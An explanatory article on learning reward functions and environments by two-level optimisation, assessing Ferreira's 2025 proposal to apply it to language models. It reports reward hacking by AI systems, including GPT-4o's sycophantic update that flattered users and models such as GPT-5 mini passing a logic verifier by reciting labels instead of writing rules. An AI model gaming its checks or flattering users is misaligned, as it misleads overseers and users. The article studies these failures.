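# Learning reward functions and training environments by two-level optimisation for task success

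## Proxy rewards and the proposal to learn better ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. The agent gets good at whatever the reward measures. For most tasks that people care about, the reward measures a proxy, something close to what the designer wants, such as a thumbs-up or a passed test. Designers normally write the reward by hand or fit it to people's judgments, then hold it fixed while the agent trains.

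A smaller line of research treats the reward as something to learn too. An outer loop varies the reward, or the whole environment that supplies it, and an inner loop trains an agent on each version. The outer loop then checks how well the trained agents do at the real task and moves towards the versions that produced better agents. Ferreira's (2025) doctoral dissertation at the University of Freiburg, *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, suggested extending this method from small control problems to large language models. Whether that would work depends on several linked claims about rewards and tests of success, some much stronger than others.

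### States, actions and rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms using a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, such as 65°F, and the *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *environment* is everything that determines the new state and reward after an action, including how fast the room warms and cools, which the thermostat cannot change. An untrained policy is close to random, so the temperature swings. Over many episodes, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, and the policy settles on heating the room when it is cold.

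In symbols, a policy π picks action aₜ in state sₜ, the environment returns the reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. CartPole, a standard test problem, has the same parts, but its state consists of more numbers. These are the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole balanced on it. The actions push the cart left or right, and each step with the pole still up earns a reward of 1.

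Language models fit this scheme with some bending. The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as a single action, so an ordinary training episode is one step long and needs no discounting. The policy is not random at the start either, since it is a model that has already learned from a large body of text. To keep training from wrecking what the model can do, designers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

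E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for prompts x and responses y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, typically the one that training started from, and β sets the price of moving. An agent that runs commands and reads the results over many turns goes back to having real states and a longer episode.

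### Training on preferences and on verifiers

Developers train on human preferences to instil qualities that nobody can write a rule for, such as helpfulness. Lambert describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They then collected people's choices between pairs of responses and used them to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a number, with higher numbers for the kind of response people chose. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's output as the reward instead of human ratings.

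Where answers are checkable, developers can instead use a *verifier*, a program that decides whether an output is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier compares a response with a known solution or runs the code in it against tests, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained base. They rewarded it for a correct final answer or working code and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the reasoning tasks, they avoided neural reward models, which they had found open to exploitation in large-scale training.

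DeepSeek's update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the current model write a group of responses to each question, 16 in this case. The advantage of response i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards), which is positive if its reward is above the group's average. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also limits the size of each step and applies a KL penalty like the one above.

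### Proxies and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they want, though the two can diverge. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a reward or test without doing what its designer meant it to measure. Both preference rewards and rule-based rewards have led to reward hacking.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable response. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened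 the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the separate effect of the clicks is unknown.

Before the release, the company's offline test results were generally good, and the small group of users in the trial seemed to like the model. But some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. An outer loop that scored rewards on those tests and user reactions would probably have kept the new signal.

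Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek provide a cleaner measurement of a preference reward failing. They plot a run in which the score from their helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In the final model's last stage of reinforcement learning, they used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

Rule-based rewards can also be gamed, though they look safer because they don't depend on human taste. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task in which models read descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave every train in the list the right label. A response that lists the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound,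 and so on) passes this check without containing a rule. To catch such responses, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, left the colours and other attributes unchanged, and checked the same response again. A list of labels fails this second check because it depends on the original names, while a real rule still passes.

Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high. Models without training on verifiers, among them GPT-4o, produced none. That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the openly documented Olmo 3 models, which did train on verifiers, also produced none. (A successor with longer verifier training produced 13.)

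The controlled experiment is much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, identical except for the verifier. With the labels-only verifier, the reward and the score after renaming moved together until about step 250, then diverged, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming built into the reward, the gap stayed near zero. At least for this model and this kind of puzzle, a flawed check was enough to teach the shortcut, which a better check alone prevented.

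Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return on the proxy while lowering it on the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. Switching to a plan that scores higher on this proxy gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true total never falls.

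Safe cases like this are rare. Expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so it is linear in those frequencies, and two different linear functions will nearly always disagree about some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two ranks them all equal. For any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, though the theorem does not show that training will make that change. Useful exceptions can exist when the set of policies is finite.

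*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy, though the two may differ wildly in situations that rarely or never arise under it. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that definition the train experiment may not count, because the score after renaming levelled off and did not collapse. Most people would still call reciting the labels hacking, as Helff and colleagues do.

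### Choosing a reward by what it produces

In all these cases someone settled on a reward and found out afterwards what it taught. The two-level approach makes the finding out part of the method. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem like this:

ψ* = argmax over ψ of F(θ*(ψ); E_real)

subject to θ*(ψ) = argmax over θ of F(θ; E_ψ)

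θ is the agent's parameters, and ψ is the parameters of the reward or environment that the outer loop learns. F(θ; E) is the expected total reward of agent θ in environment E. The lower line is the inner loop, which trains an agent to maximise its expected total reward in the learned environment E_ψ. The upper line is the outer loop, which searches for the ψ whose trained agent scores highest in the real environment, where the score is the success measure. In practice the inner loop is a training run of limited length, so θ*(ψ) is whatever agent that run produces.

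The real environment does not depend on ψ, so a learned reward or environment affects the success measure only through the agent it trains. Neither the learned reward's resemblance to the real one nor the learned environment's predictive accuracy is scored directly.

The scheme has two versions. A *synthetic environment* is a learned model that supplies both the next states and the rewards. A *reward network* keeps the real environment's states and changes only the reward, either adding to it or replacing it. One kind of reward network uses *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the ordinary reward, where Φ is a learned function of the state and γ is the discount factor. This addition doesn't change which policies are best. In the 2022 experiments, both versions produced agents that solved small control tasks such as CartPole.

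Two-level learning still requires someone to define success and supply the upper-level score. This is easy in CartPole, where the pole is either up or down, but no such signal exists for an essay or a research plan. Using the score at the upper level still helps, because a score that arrives late or rarely can be good enough for comparing trained agents even if it is poor for training them.

### Ferreira's 2025 proposal

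The proposal takes up one paragraph of "Takeaways and Outlook", the closing chapter of Ferreira's dissertation, which is largely about choosing and fine-tuning pretrained models. Ferreira argues that reward models for language models optimise proxies, such as human preferences, outcome checks or rules, rather than task success. According to Ferreira, this leads either to models that exploit shortcuts or to complicated training in many stages.

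Ferreira proposes applying the two-level framework to a language-model agent instead of a control agent, in a task such as constrained code generation or mathematics. The outer loop would learn a reward model that brings out task-solving behaviour. Potential-based shaping could ground the learned reward in verifiable outcomes, such as whether code executes or answers are consistent. Ferreira hopes this would reduce shortcuts and reliance on "brittle human judgments", and eventually bring agents closer to open-ended problem-solving.

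This is a suggestion for future work. It reports no experiment and gives no algorithm for the language-model case, and nearly every verb in it comes with a "may" or a "could". The argument is still worth taking apart, because each step is open to testing on its own:

1. The rewards that developers now use for language models are proxies, and models exploit the difference.
2. A designer can choose a reward by its effect, keeping the one whose trained agent succeeds most at the real task.
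3. The method carries over from small control tasks to language-model agents.
4. Grounding the learned reward in verifiable outcomes limits shortcuts.
5. The result extends to open-ended problems, for which nobody can write a complete test of success in advance.

The cases above support premise 1 well, but one of Ferreira's own examples doesn't fit the remedy well. The dissertation cites the DeepSeek work for two examples of shortcuts, poor readability and language mixing. Those problems appeared in R1-Zero, which was trained on rule-based rewards alone, without human preferences. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. When they tested a reward for keeping to one language on a smaller model, mathematics scores held level and coding scores dropped slightly. Language mixing was therefore hardly a failure as measured by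 tasks solved, and maximising that measure in an outer loop would have given no reason to remove it. DeepSeek removed it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The obvious worry about premise 3 is cost. Ferreira concedes that learning synthetic environments takes a lot of computation even in the fairly controlled setting of ordinary reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's single training run took about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at the rental price that Guo and colleagues assume. The 2022 search on CartPole often needed about 50 rounds of 16 candidates, with a new training run for each candidate, or about 800 runs in total. At R1-Zero's price, that many runs would cost about $160 million. Nobody would run the search that way, and smaller models or shorter runs would cost far less, but someone would then have to show that a reward learned on a small model still helps a large one.

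The paragraph itself weakens premise 4. Ferreira counts outcome-based and rule-based rewards as proxies, along with human preferences, but then proposes to ground the learned reward in verifiable outcomes, which a program checks by rule. If a check is a proxy when the model trains on it, it is still a proxy in the outer loop. The two examples are also weak checks, because code can run and still compute the wrong thing, and answers can agree with each other and all be wrong. Potential-based shaping doesn't fix this. It leaves the best policies unchanged, so a shortcut that earns full marks from the verifier still earns them after shaping. At most, shaping can make it easier for the model to find a genuine solution first.

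On a more charitable reading, the verifier only grades finished agents on tasks they have not trained on. This would create much less optimisation pressure to exploit its flaws than using it to reward every response. That seems plausible but needs to be tested experimentally.

Researchers disagree about how much verifier flaws matter in ordinary training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out conditions under which training raises the verifier's reward while lowering correctness, and shows this happening in a language model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls in controlled settings, and found that search and simple reinforcement learning exploited them to get high reward with low correctness. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), however, cites work in which up to 20% noise in the verifier left validation reward within one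 point of clean training. It also cites a comparison suggesting that the base model already wrote the wrong programs that trained models produced. But it cites contrary results too, in which training amplified hacking from a trace of contamination, or systematic verifier errors led to delay, plateau or collapse.

These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Random errors affect good and bad responses alike and mostly average out over many samples. A systematic error rewards the same wrong thing every time, so a model can learn it. The label-reciting trick was a systematic error. If that is right, premise 4 depends more on whether a verifier's errors are systematic than on how often they occur.

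There is very little evidence on premise 5. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Where they had no reliable signal, they used human annotation to create training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. An outer loop would have the same problem, because it also needs a score for the finished agent.

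## Why the best reward to learn from can differ from the goal

A designer can choose a reward by the agent it produces (Premise 2). Doing so helps only if some reward produces a better agent than the success measure itself would. If none does, the designer can train on the success measure and skip the outer loop.

An extra reward may help a program learn to win at chess, even though rewarding anything other than winning risks teaching it something else. A win comes only once per game, after dozens of moves, and carries little information about which moves mattered. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a University of Michigan dissertation, suggests an extra reward for taking the opponent's queen, which isn't the goal but happens earlier in the game and usually helps the program win. This reward might help a weak program a lot, but it wouldn't help one that already played perfectly.

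### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem by separating two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. The designer has an objective F, which scores a whole history h of the agent's life. The agent has a reward r, which its learning algorithm tries to maximise. The optimal reward is

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ]

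where h is the history that results when a given agent learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some collection, and R is the set of rewards that the designer is willing to consider. Singh and his co-authors were thinking of animals. In their version F is reproductive fitness, evolution is the outer loop and an animal's lifetime of learning is the inner loop.

This is nearly the two-level problem that Ferreira and colleagues later wrote down. They score the agent after training, whereas F here covers its whole lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly, so rewards that make the agent learn quickly score higher.

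The optimal reward is by definition the best one in R, so if R includes the designer's own objective, written as a reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than that objective. But a search that scores each candidate on a few noisy training runs may miss the optimum and return a reward that does worse.

In one of the 2009 experiments, the agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with internal walls. Food and water are in different corners, which change between lifetimes but not within one. Each meal raises fitness by 1 and stops hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

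The researchers tried 3,240 rewards. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each reward, they measured how much the agent ate in a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards beat the best reward that depended on hunger alone, and all of those that did penalised thirst to some degree. The winner gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 even though the fitness score ignores thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because agents with too strong an incentive to drink didn't eat often enough.

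Given enough time, Q-learning also converges on the best behaviour with the hunger-only reward. So the penalty for thirst probably helped by making the agent learn faster, and its advantage would have been smaller if the agent had lived much longer.

### The gain depends on the agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that, in general, a reward that differs from the goal helps because the agent is limited, for example by a short lifetime, a short planning horizon or poor information. They also argued that the right reward depends on the limit.

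They tested this on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The agent learns how the grid works and plans d steps ahead. From the worst position, it needs to look 8 steps ahead to find the reward. For each d from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mixture of the designer's reward and a bonus for actions that the agent had not recently taken in its current state.

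At d = 0 the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so the bonus made no difference. At d = 8 or more the designer's reward already produced the best possible behaviour. Between those depths the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. An agent that can't find the worm within its planning horizon has no basis for choosing a direction, but the bonus makes it explore systematically.

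In a variant of the experiment, the designer's own reward did far worse than random movement. The agent plans without a depth limit, but it can't see the worm until it reaches it and doesn't keep track of where it has already looked. With the designer's reward, it got stuck and ate about one worm per 116,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 6 per 1,000 steps, and an agent with the best mixture, which put most of its weight on the exploration bonus, ate about 75. However, an agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate 115 per 1,000 steps without any special reward. The learned reward achieved about two thirds of that, so removing the agent's memory limitation is better than changing the reward when the designer can do it.

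Sorg and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's objective, and Sorg's dissertation gives a short argument for this. An unlimited agent that trains on the designer's objective already achieves the highest expected score that any agent can, so no other reward can raise it. The possible gain from changing the reward therefore shrinks as agents get better.

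Present language models are well short of that limit. If a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, every attempt gets the same reward, so the advantage in GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A reward that scored the more promising failures higher could help, and this is the strongest argument for premise 2.

The optimal reward can also reverse the designer's ranking of outcomes. In another of Sorg's experiments, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Worms are easy to eat, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. With a lifetime of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit from it, so the best reward is strongly positive for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish. At 26,000 steps, it becomes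 positive for fish and negative for worms.

### A corridor with five cells

A small example shows why extra reward helps and how it goes wrong. An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 4 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 20 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either direction in cell 1, because neither move earns a reward. If it breaks ties at random and moving left in cell 0 leaves it in place, then without a time limit it would take 11 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 3 by the direct route.

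Suppose now that each cell s has a *potential* of s/4, and the change in potential is added to the reward at every step. A rightward step then earns an extra 0.25 and a leftward step loses 0.25, so the one-step agent goes straight to the goal. The additions sum to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on every path from cell 1 to cell 4, because each leftward step cancels a rightward one. An agent that plans the whole episode therefore gets 1.75 for any path to the goal and has no incentive to take a detour.

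Suppose the designer leaves out the penalty and gives a reward of 0.25 for each rightward step and nothing for leftward ones. The direct route still earns 1.75. But an agent can earn more by stepping back and forth before it reaches the goal. If it arrives on step 19, it has made 11 rightward steps and 8 leftward ones, and earns 11 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.75, the most possible within the limit.

| Reward | Agent that looks one step ahead | Agent that plans the whole episode |
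|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | Wanders until it is next to the goal | Reaches the goal, with no preference for speed |
| Plus the change in potential | Goes straight there | Reaches the goal, with no preference for speed |
| Plus 0.25 per rightward step | Goes straight there | Moves back and forth, arrives on step 19 |

The one-sided bonus works well for the short-sighted agent. An outer loop that tested it only on such agents would not detect the problem, which would appear when a better planner was given the same reward. This is a general risk when a search fits a reward to a limited agent. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly every learned reward ranks some pair of policies differently from the true reward, and a stronger agent is more likely to find the policies where the difference matters. The risk is particularly relevant to learning a reward on a small language model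 to save money and then using it to train a large one.

If the success measure counts only whether the agent reached the goal within 20 steps, the agent that arrives on step 19 gets the maximum score. The outer loop can detect the problem only if it also scores speed.

Real training runs have produced the same failure. Sorg recounts that in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction.

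### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) explained such failures and proved that potential-based shaping avoids them. This method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor in the agent's return and Φ is any function of the state. The set of optimal policies stays the same. The corridor example is the case γ = 1 and Φ(s) = s/4.

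The proof is a matter of adding up the extra reward along a path of T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1

Each state between the first and the last appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the two ends remain. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the other term vanishes, then

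J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[ Φ(s₀) ]

for every policy π. All policies lose the same amount and their whole ranking stays as it was, including the best ones.

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) must vanish, or at least be the same for every policy. It shrinks to zero in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task does end, the designer can set Φ to zero in every final state. Φ(4) = 1 works in the corridor because subtracting 1 from every potential makes it zero at the goal without changing the differences between potentials.

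Time limits are easier to overlook. Suppose cell 3 had a potential of 5. An agent standing there when time ran out would collect 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 from the additions, while reaching the goal would still earn a total of 1.75, so the best policy would be to avoid the goal. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the time limit as a final state with zero potential. An outer loop that learns Φ needs this condition built in, because nothing else stops it from learning a potential that rewards avoiding the goal.

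Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any addition that isn't a difference of potentials can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. Other additions can be safe if the designer knows more about the environment. In the corridor, with γ = 0.99 and no time limit, a one-sided bonus of 0.01 per rightward step does no harm, because the delay from a detour loses more reward than the extra bonus adds. With a bonus of 0.25, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 12.6, compared with about 1.7 for the direct route.

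The online notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result to Porteus in 1975 and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time. This extension is useful for two-level learning because the potential may change while the agent trains.

### Limits of the shaping theorem

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimal policy for the designer's original reward, so any flaw in that reward remains. If a faulty sensor in the corridor also gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode when the agent reached cell 0, the best policy with discounting would be to take a single step left, and correct shaping would not change that.

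The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent will have learned when training stops. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for Q-learning and similar algorithms, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as raising the initial value estimates by Φ in each state. In effect, shaping is a first guess at which states are good. The theorem holds whether the guess is good and speeds up learning or is bad and slows it down. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that this kind of shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping rewards, though it was much less sensitive to how large the designer made the terms.

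The effect of a first guess also fades as the agent learns. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes it less useful for agents that can never reach the optimum. The worm-hunting agent can't remember where it has looked, so it needs to explore for its whole life. It needs a reward that permanently changes which policy is best, which potential-based shaping cannot provide.

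Sorg compared potential-based rewards with unrestricted ones. If an agent's only limit is that it plans just a few steps ahead, a good potential can correct the problem completely, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) estimates the value of everything beyond the horizon. Many planners have a second limit, which is that they estimate the outcome of each action from a few random samples. Sorg tested a planner that drew two samples per action, in 5 × 5 mazes with pits that sent the agent back to the start. Unrestricted learned rewards did better than learned potentials at every planning depth Sorg tried.

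Unrestricted rewards can correct more of an agent's weaknesses than potential-based shaping can, but they may favour the wrong policy once the agent improves. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk because it doesn't change which policy is best.

Shaping has no effect in ordinary language-model training with GRPO. Each episode is one step long, so with the final potential set to zero, the shaping term is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the term. Ferreira's suggestion to use shaping could work only if training split the task into several steps, such as successive tool calls or partial solutions, and gave each intermediate state its own potential.

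### What learned rewards have captured

The early experiments searched over a few numbers. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward and adjusted it using meta-gradients, which measure how the agent's success changes with the reward's parameters. The network's input is the agent's whole history across the episodes of its lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a new, untrained agent, and only the reward network carries over. Success is the total task reward over the lifetime.

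Their tasks are small grid worlds, each of which makes a different kind of knowledge useful:

- In one, the goal is invisible and stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. Standard curiosity bonuses kept the agent exploring after it had found the goal.
- In another, the agent must pick up a key before it can open any of three boxes, whose values vary between lifetimes. The key itself pays nothing. Agents that trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored the boxes almost optimally.
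- In a third, two objects swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current habit. This made its behaviour more random, and it adapted faster once the values changed.

These results show that a reward can hold fairly elaborate knowledge about how to learn a task. They are weaker evidence that learned rewards beat other methods, because the reward network had trained on many lifetimes of the same kind of task, while the agents with the task reward or a curiosity bonus started from scratch each time.

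A fairer comparison is with methods that also carry knowledge from one lifetime to the next. One of these, RL², trains a recurrent network over many lifetimes to adapt its own behaviour, and it performed better than the learned reward. Its agents could already navigate the grid at the start of a lifetime, while agents with the learned reward started from random behaviour.

The learned reward did better when something about the agent changed. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the meaning of left and right, and of up and down, the learned reward still trained good agents because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. RL² did poorly because its policy relied on the old meanings. The learned reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for Q-learning agents, although the researchers had developed it on actor-critic agents, which learn a policy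 and a value estimate together.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a reward on one model and use it on another. But all of these agents were small learners that began from random behaviour in the same simple worlds. The results don't cover the case where the corridor bonus failed, in which the new agent is a much stronger planner than the agents used to learn the reward.

A learned reward can also be useful when there is no task reward. In an experiment from Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper, an agent lives for 20,000 steps, and closed boxes contain food only in the second half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes worthwhile even when they held no food. The agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

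*How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) focuses on such practice periods. The agent alternates between matches, which are scored by the task reward, and practice, in which it learns only from a learned reward. The outer loop adjusts the practice reward based on how well the agent does in matches. In a corridor of eight cells, the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it carries a piece of rubbish from the left end to the bin at the right end. At the start of training, the best reward for practice was higher towards the right. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably make one delivery, and the best reward for practice was now for being at the left end without carrying rubbish, since the agent has to return there for its next load.

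So the best reward depends on both the agent's fixed limits and what it has already learned, and a reward that suits the start of training may be wrong later. Rajendran and colleagues also report gains in video games when agents practised Pong against a wall and PacMan in a maze without ghosts. They compared these agents with agents that learned only in matches, so some of the gain may have come from the extra experience.

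### Learned rewards, preference models and inverse reinforcement learning

People use "learning a reward" for three procedures. A preference model, like the one behind InstructGPT, is fitted to people's choices between responses. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain examples of behaviour, such as an expert's driving. Both are meant to recover what somebody wants, so a researcher can test them against further choices or behaviour. A reward learned by two-level optimisation has no such target, and as in the fish and worms example, it can train successful agents while reversing the designer's preferences.

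By the shaping theorem, adding a potential-based term to a reward does not change the optimal behaviour, so no amount of optimal behaviour can reveal whether the term was there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. These changes make the answer to inverse reinforcement learning ambiguous. They are useful to the outer loop, because rewards with the same optimal policies can differ greatly in how quickly a limited agent learns from them, and the outer loop can search for a faster one.

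Sorg takes the designer's definition of success as given and leaves the question of what a designer wants to other research. One of Sorg's examples is a self-driving car with a penalty for crashing and a reward for reaching its destination. Such a car may drive on the hard shoulder, because it isn't penalised for doing so. An outer loop that counted only crashes and arrivals would not favour a reward that kept the car off the shoulder.

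## How the outer loop improves a reward

Singh and colleagues found a good reward for their hungry, thirsty agent by trying 3,240 candidates, which was feasible because each candidate was only four numbers. A neural network that serves as a reward may have millions of parameters, so the outer loop can't try every possible reward. It has to start from one reward, train an agent on it and work out which small change to the reward would have produced a better agent.

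When success changes smoothly with the reward, the chain rule splits this problem in two:

dF/dψ = dF/dθ · dθ/dψ

As before, ψ is the reward's parameters, θ is the trained agent's parameters and F is the success measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates dF/dθ, the effect of the agent's parameters on success. The effect of the reward on the trained agent, dθ/dψ, is harder to estimate because the reward affects the agent through a whole training run. Some methods calculate this term, while others avoid it by comparing trained agents.

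In a small example, an agent chooses between action A, which succeeds, and action B, which fails. It picks A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and p is also the success measure. θ starts at 0, so the agent initially picks A half the time. The learned reward is η for A and 0 for B, and η also starts at 0. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so a first inner step of size 1 moves θ by η · p(1 − p) = η/4 on average. A larger η therefore gives a larger p after the step, but the outer loop has to estimate this effect from the inner loop's results.

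### Differentiating the inner optimum

Suppose the inner loop trains the agent until no small change in θ improves its objective L, so that the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero. If ψ then changes slightly, the best θ moves to wherever the gradient is zero again. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, start from this condition. Differentiating it gives

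dθ*/dψ = −[∇²_θθ L]⁻¹ · ∇²_θψ L

The matrix in square brackets, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of L for every pair of agent parameters. The other matrix holds the second derivatives for every pairing of an agent parameter with a reward parameter. This method is called *implicit differentiation*. If the inner loop has reached an optimum, the result is exact, regardless of the steps training took to get there.

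The method fails on the example as it stands because the best p is 1 for any positive η and 0 for any negative η, so success jumps at η = 0 and has no derivative there. The usual remedy is to add an entropy bonus with weight τ to the inner objective. The bonus favours random behaviour and makes the best policy p = sigmoid(η/τ), which changes smoothly with η. With τ = 1, the Hessian at the starting point is −0.25 and the mixed derivative is 0.25, so dθ*/dη = 1. Multiplying this by the sigmoid's slope at that point gives an outer gradient of 0.25.

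For an agent with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. The formula only needs the inverse Hessian multiplied by one vector, which iterative methods can approximate without writing out the matrix. The BARFI algorithm in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) uses implicit gradients to learn a reward, with computation and memory that grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. But Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampled states and rewards are an inefficient way to estimate second derivatives. Stopping the inner loop early also introduces bias, because the formula assumes the agent's gradient has reached zero.

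Yang and colleagues use the entropy bonus to avoid the Hessian. With this bonus, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the best return available after that action. The policy's derivative then depends on the derivatives of returns. These are discounted sums of the reward's gradient along the agent's path, which the outer loop can estimate by running the agent.

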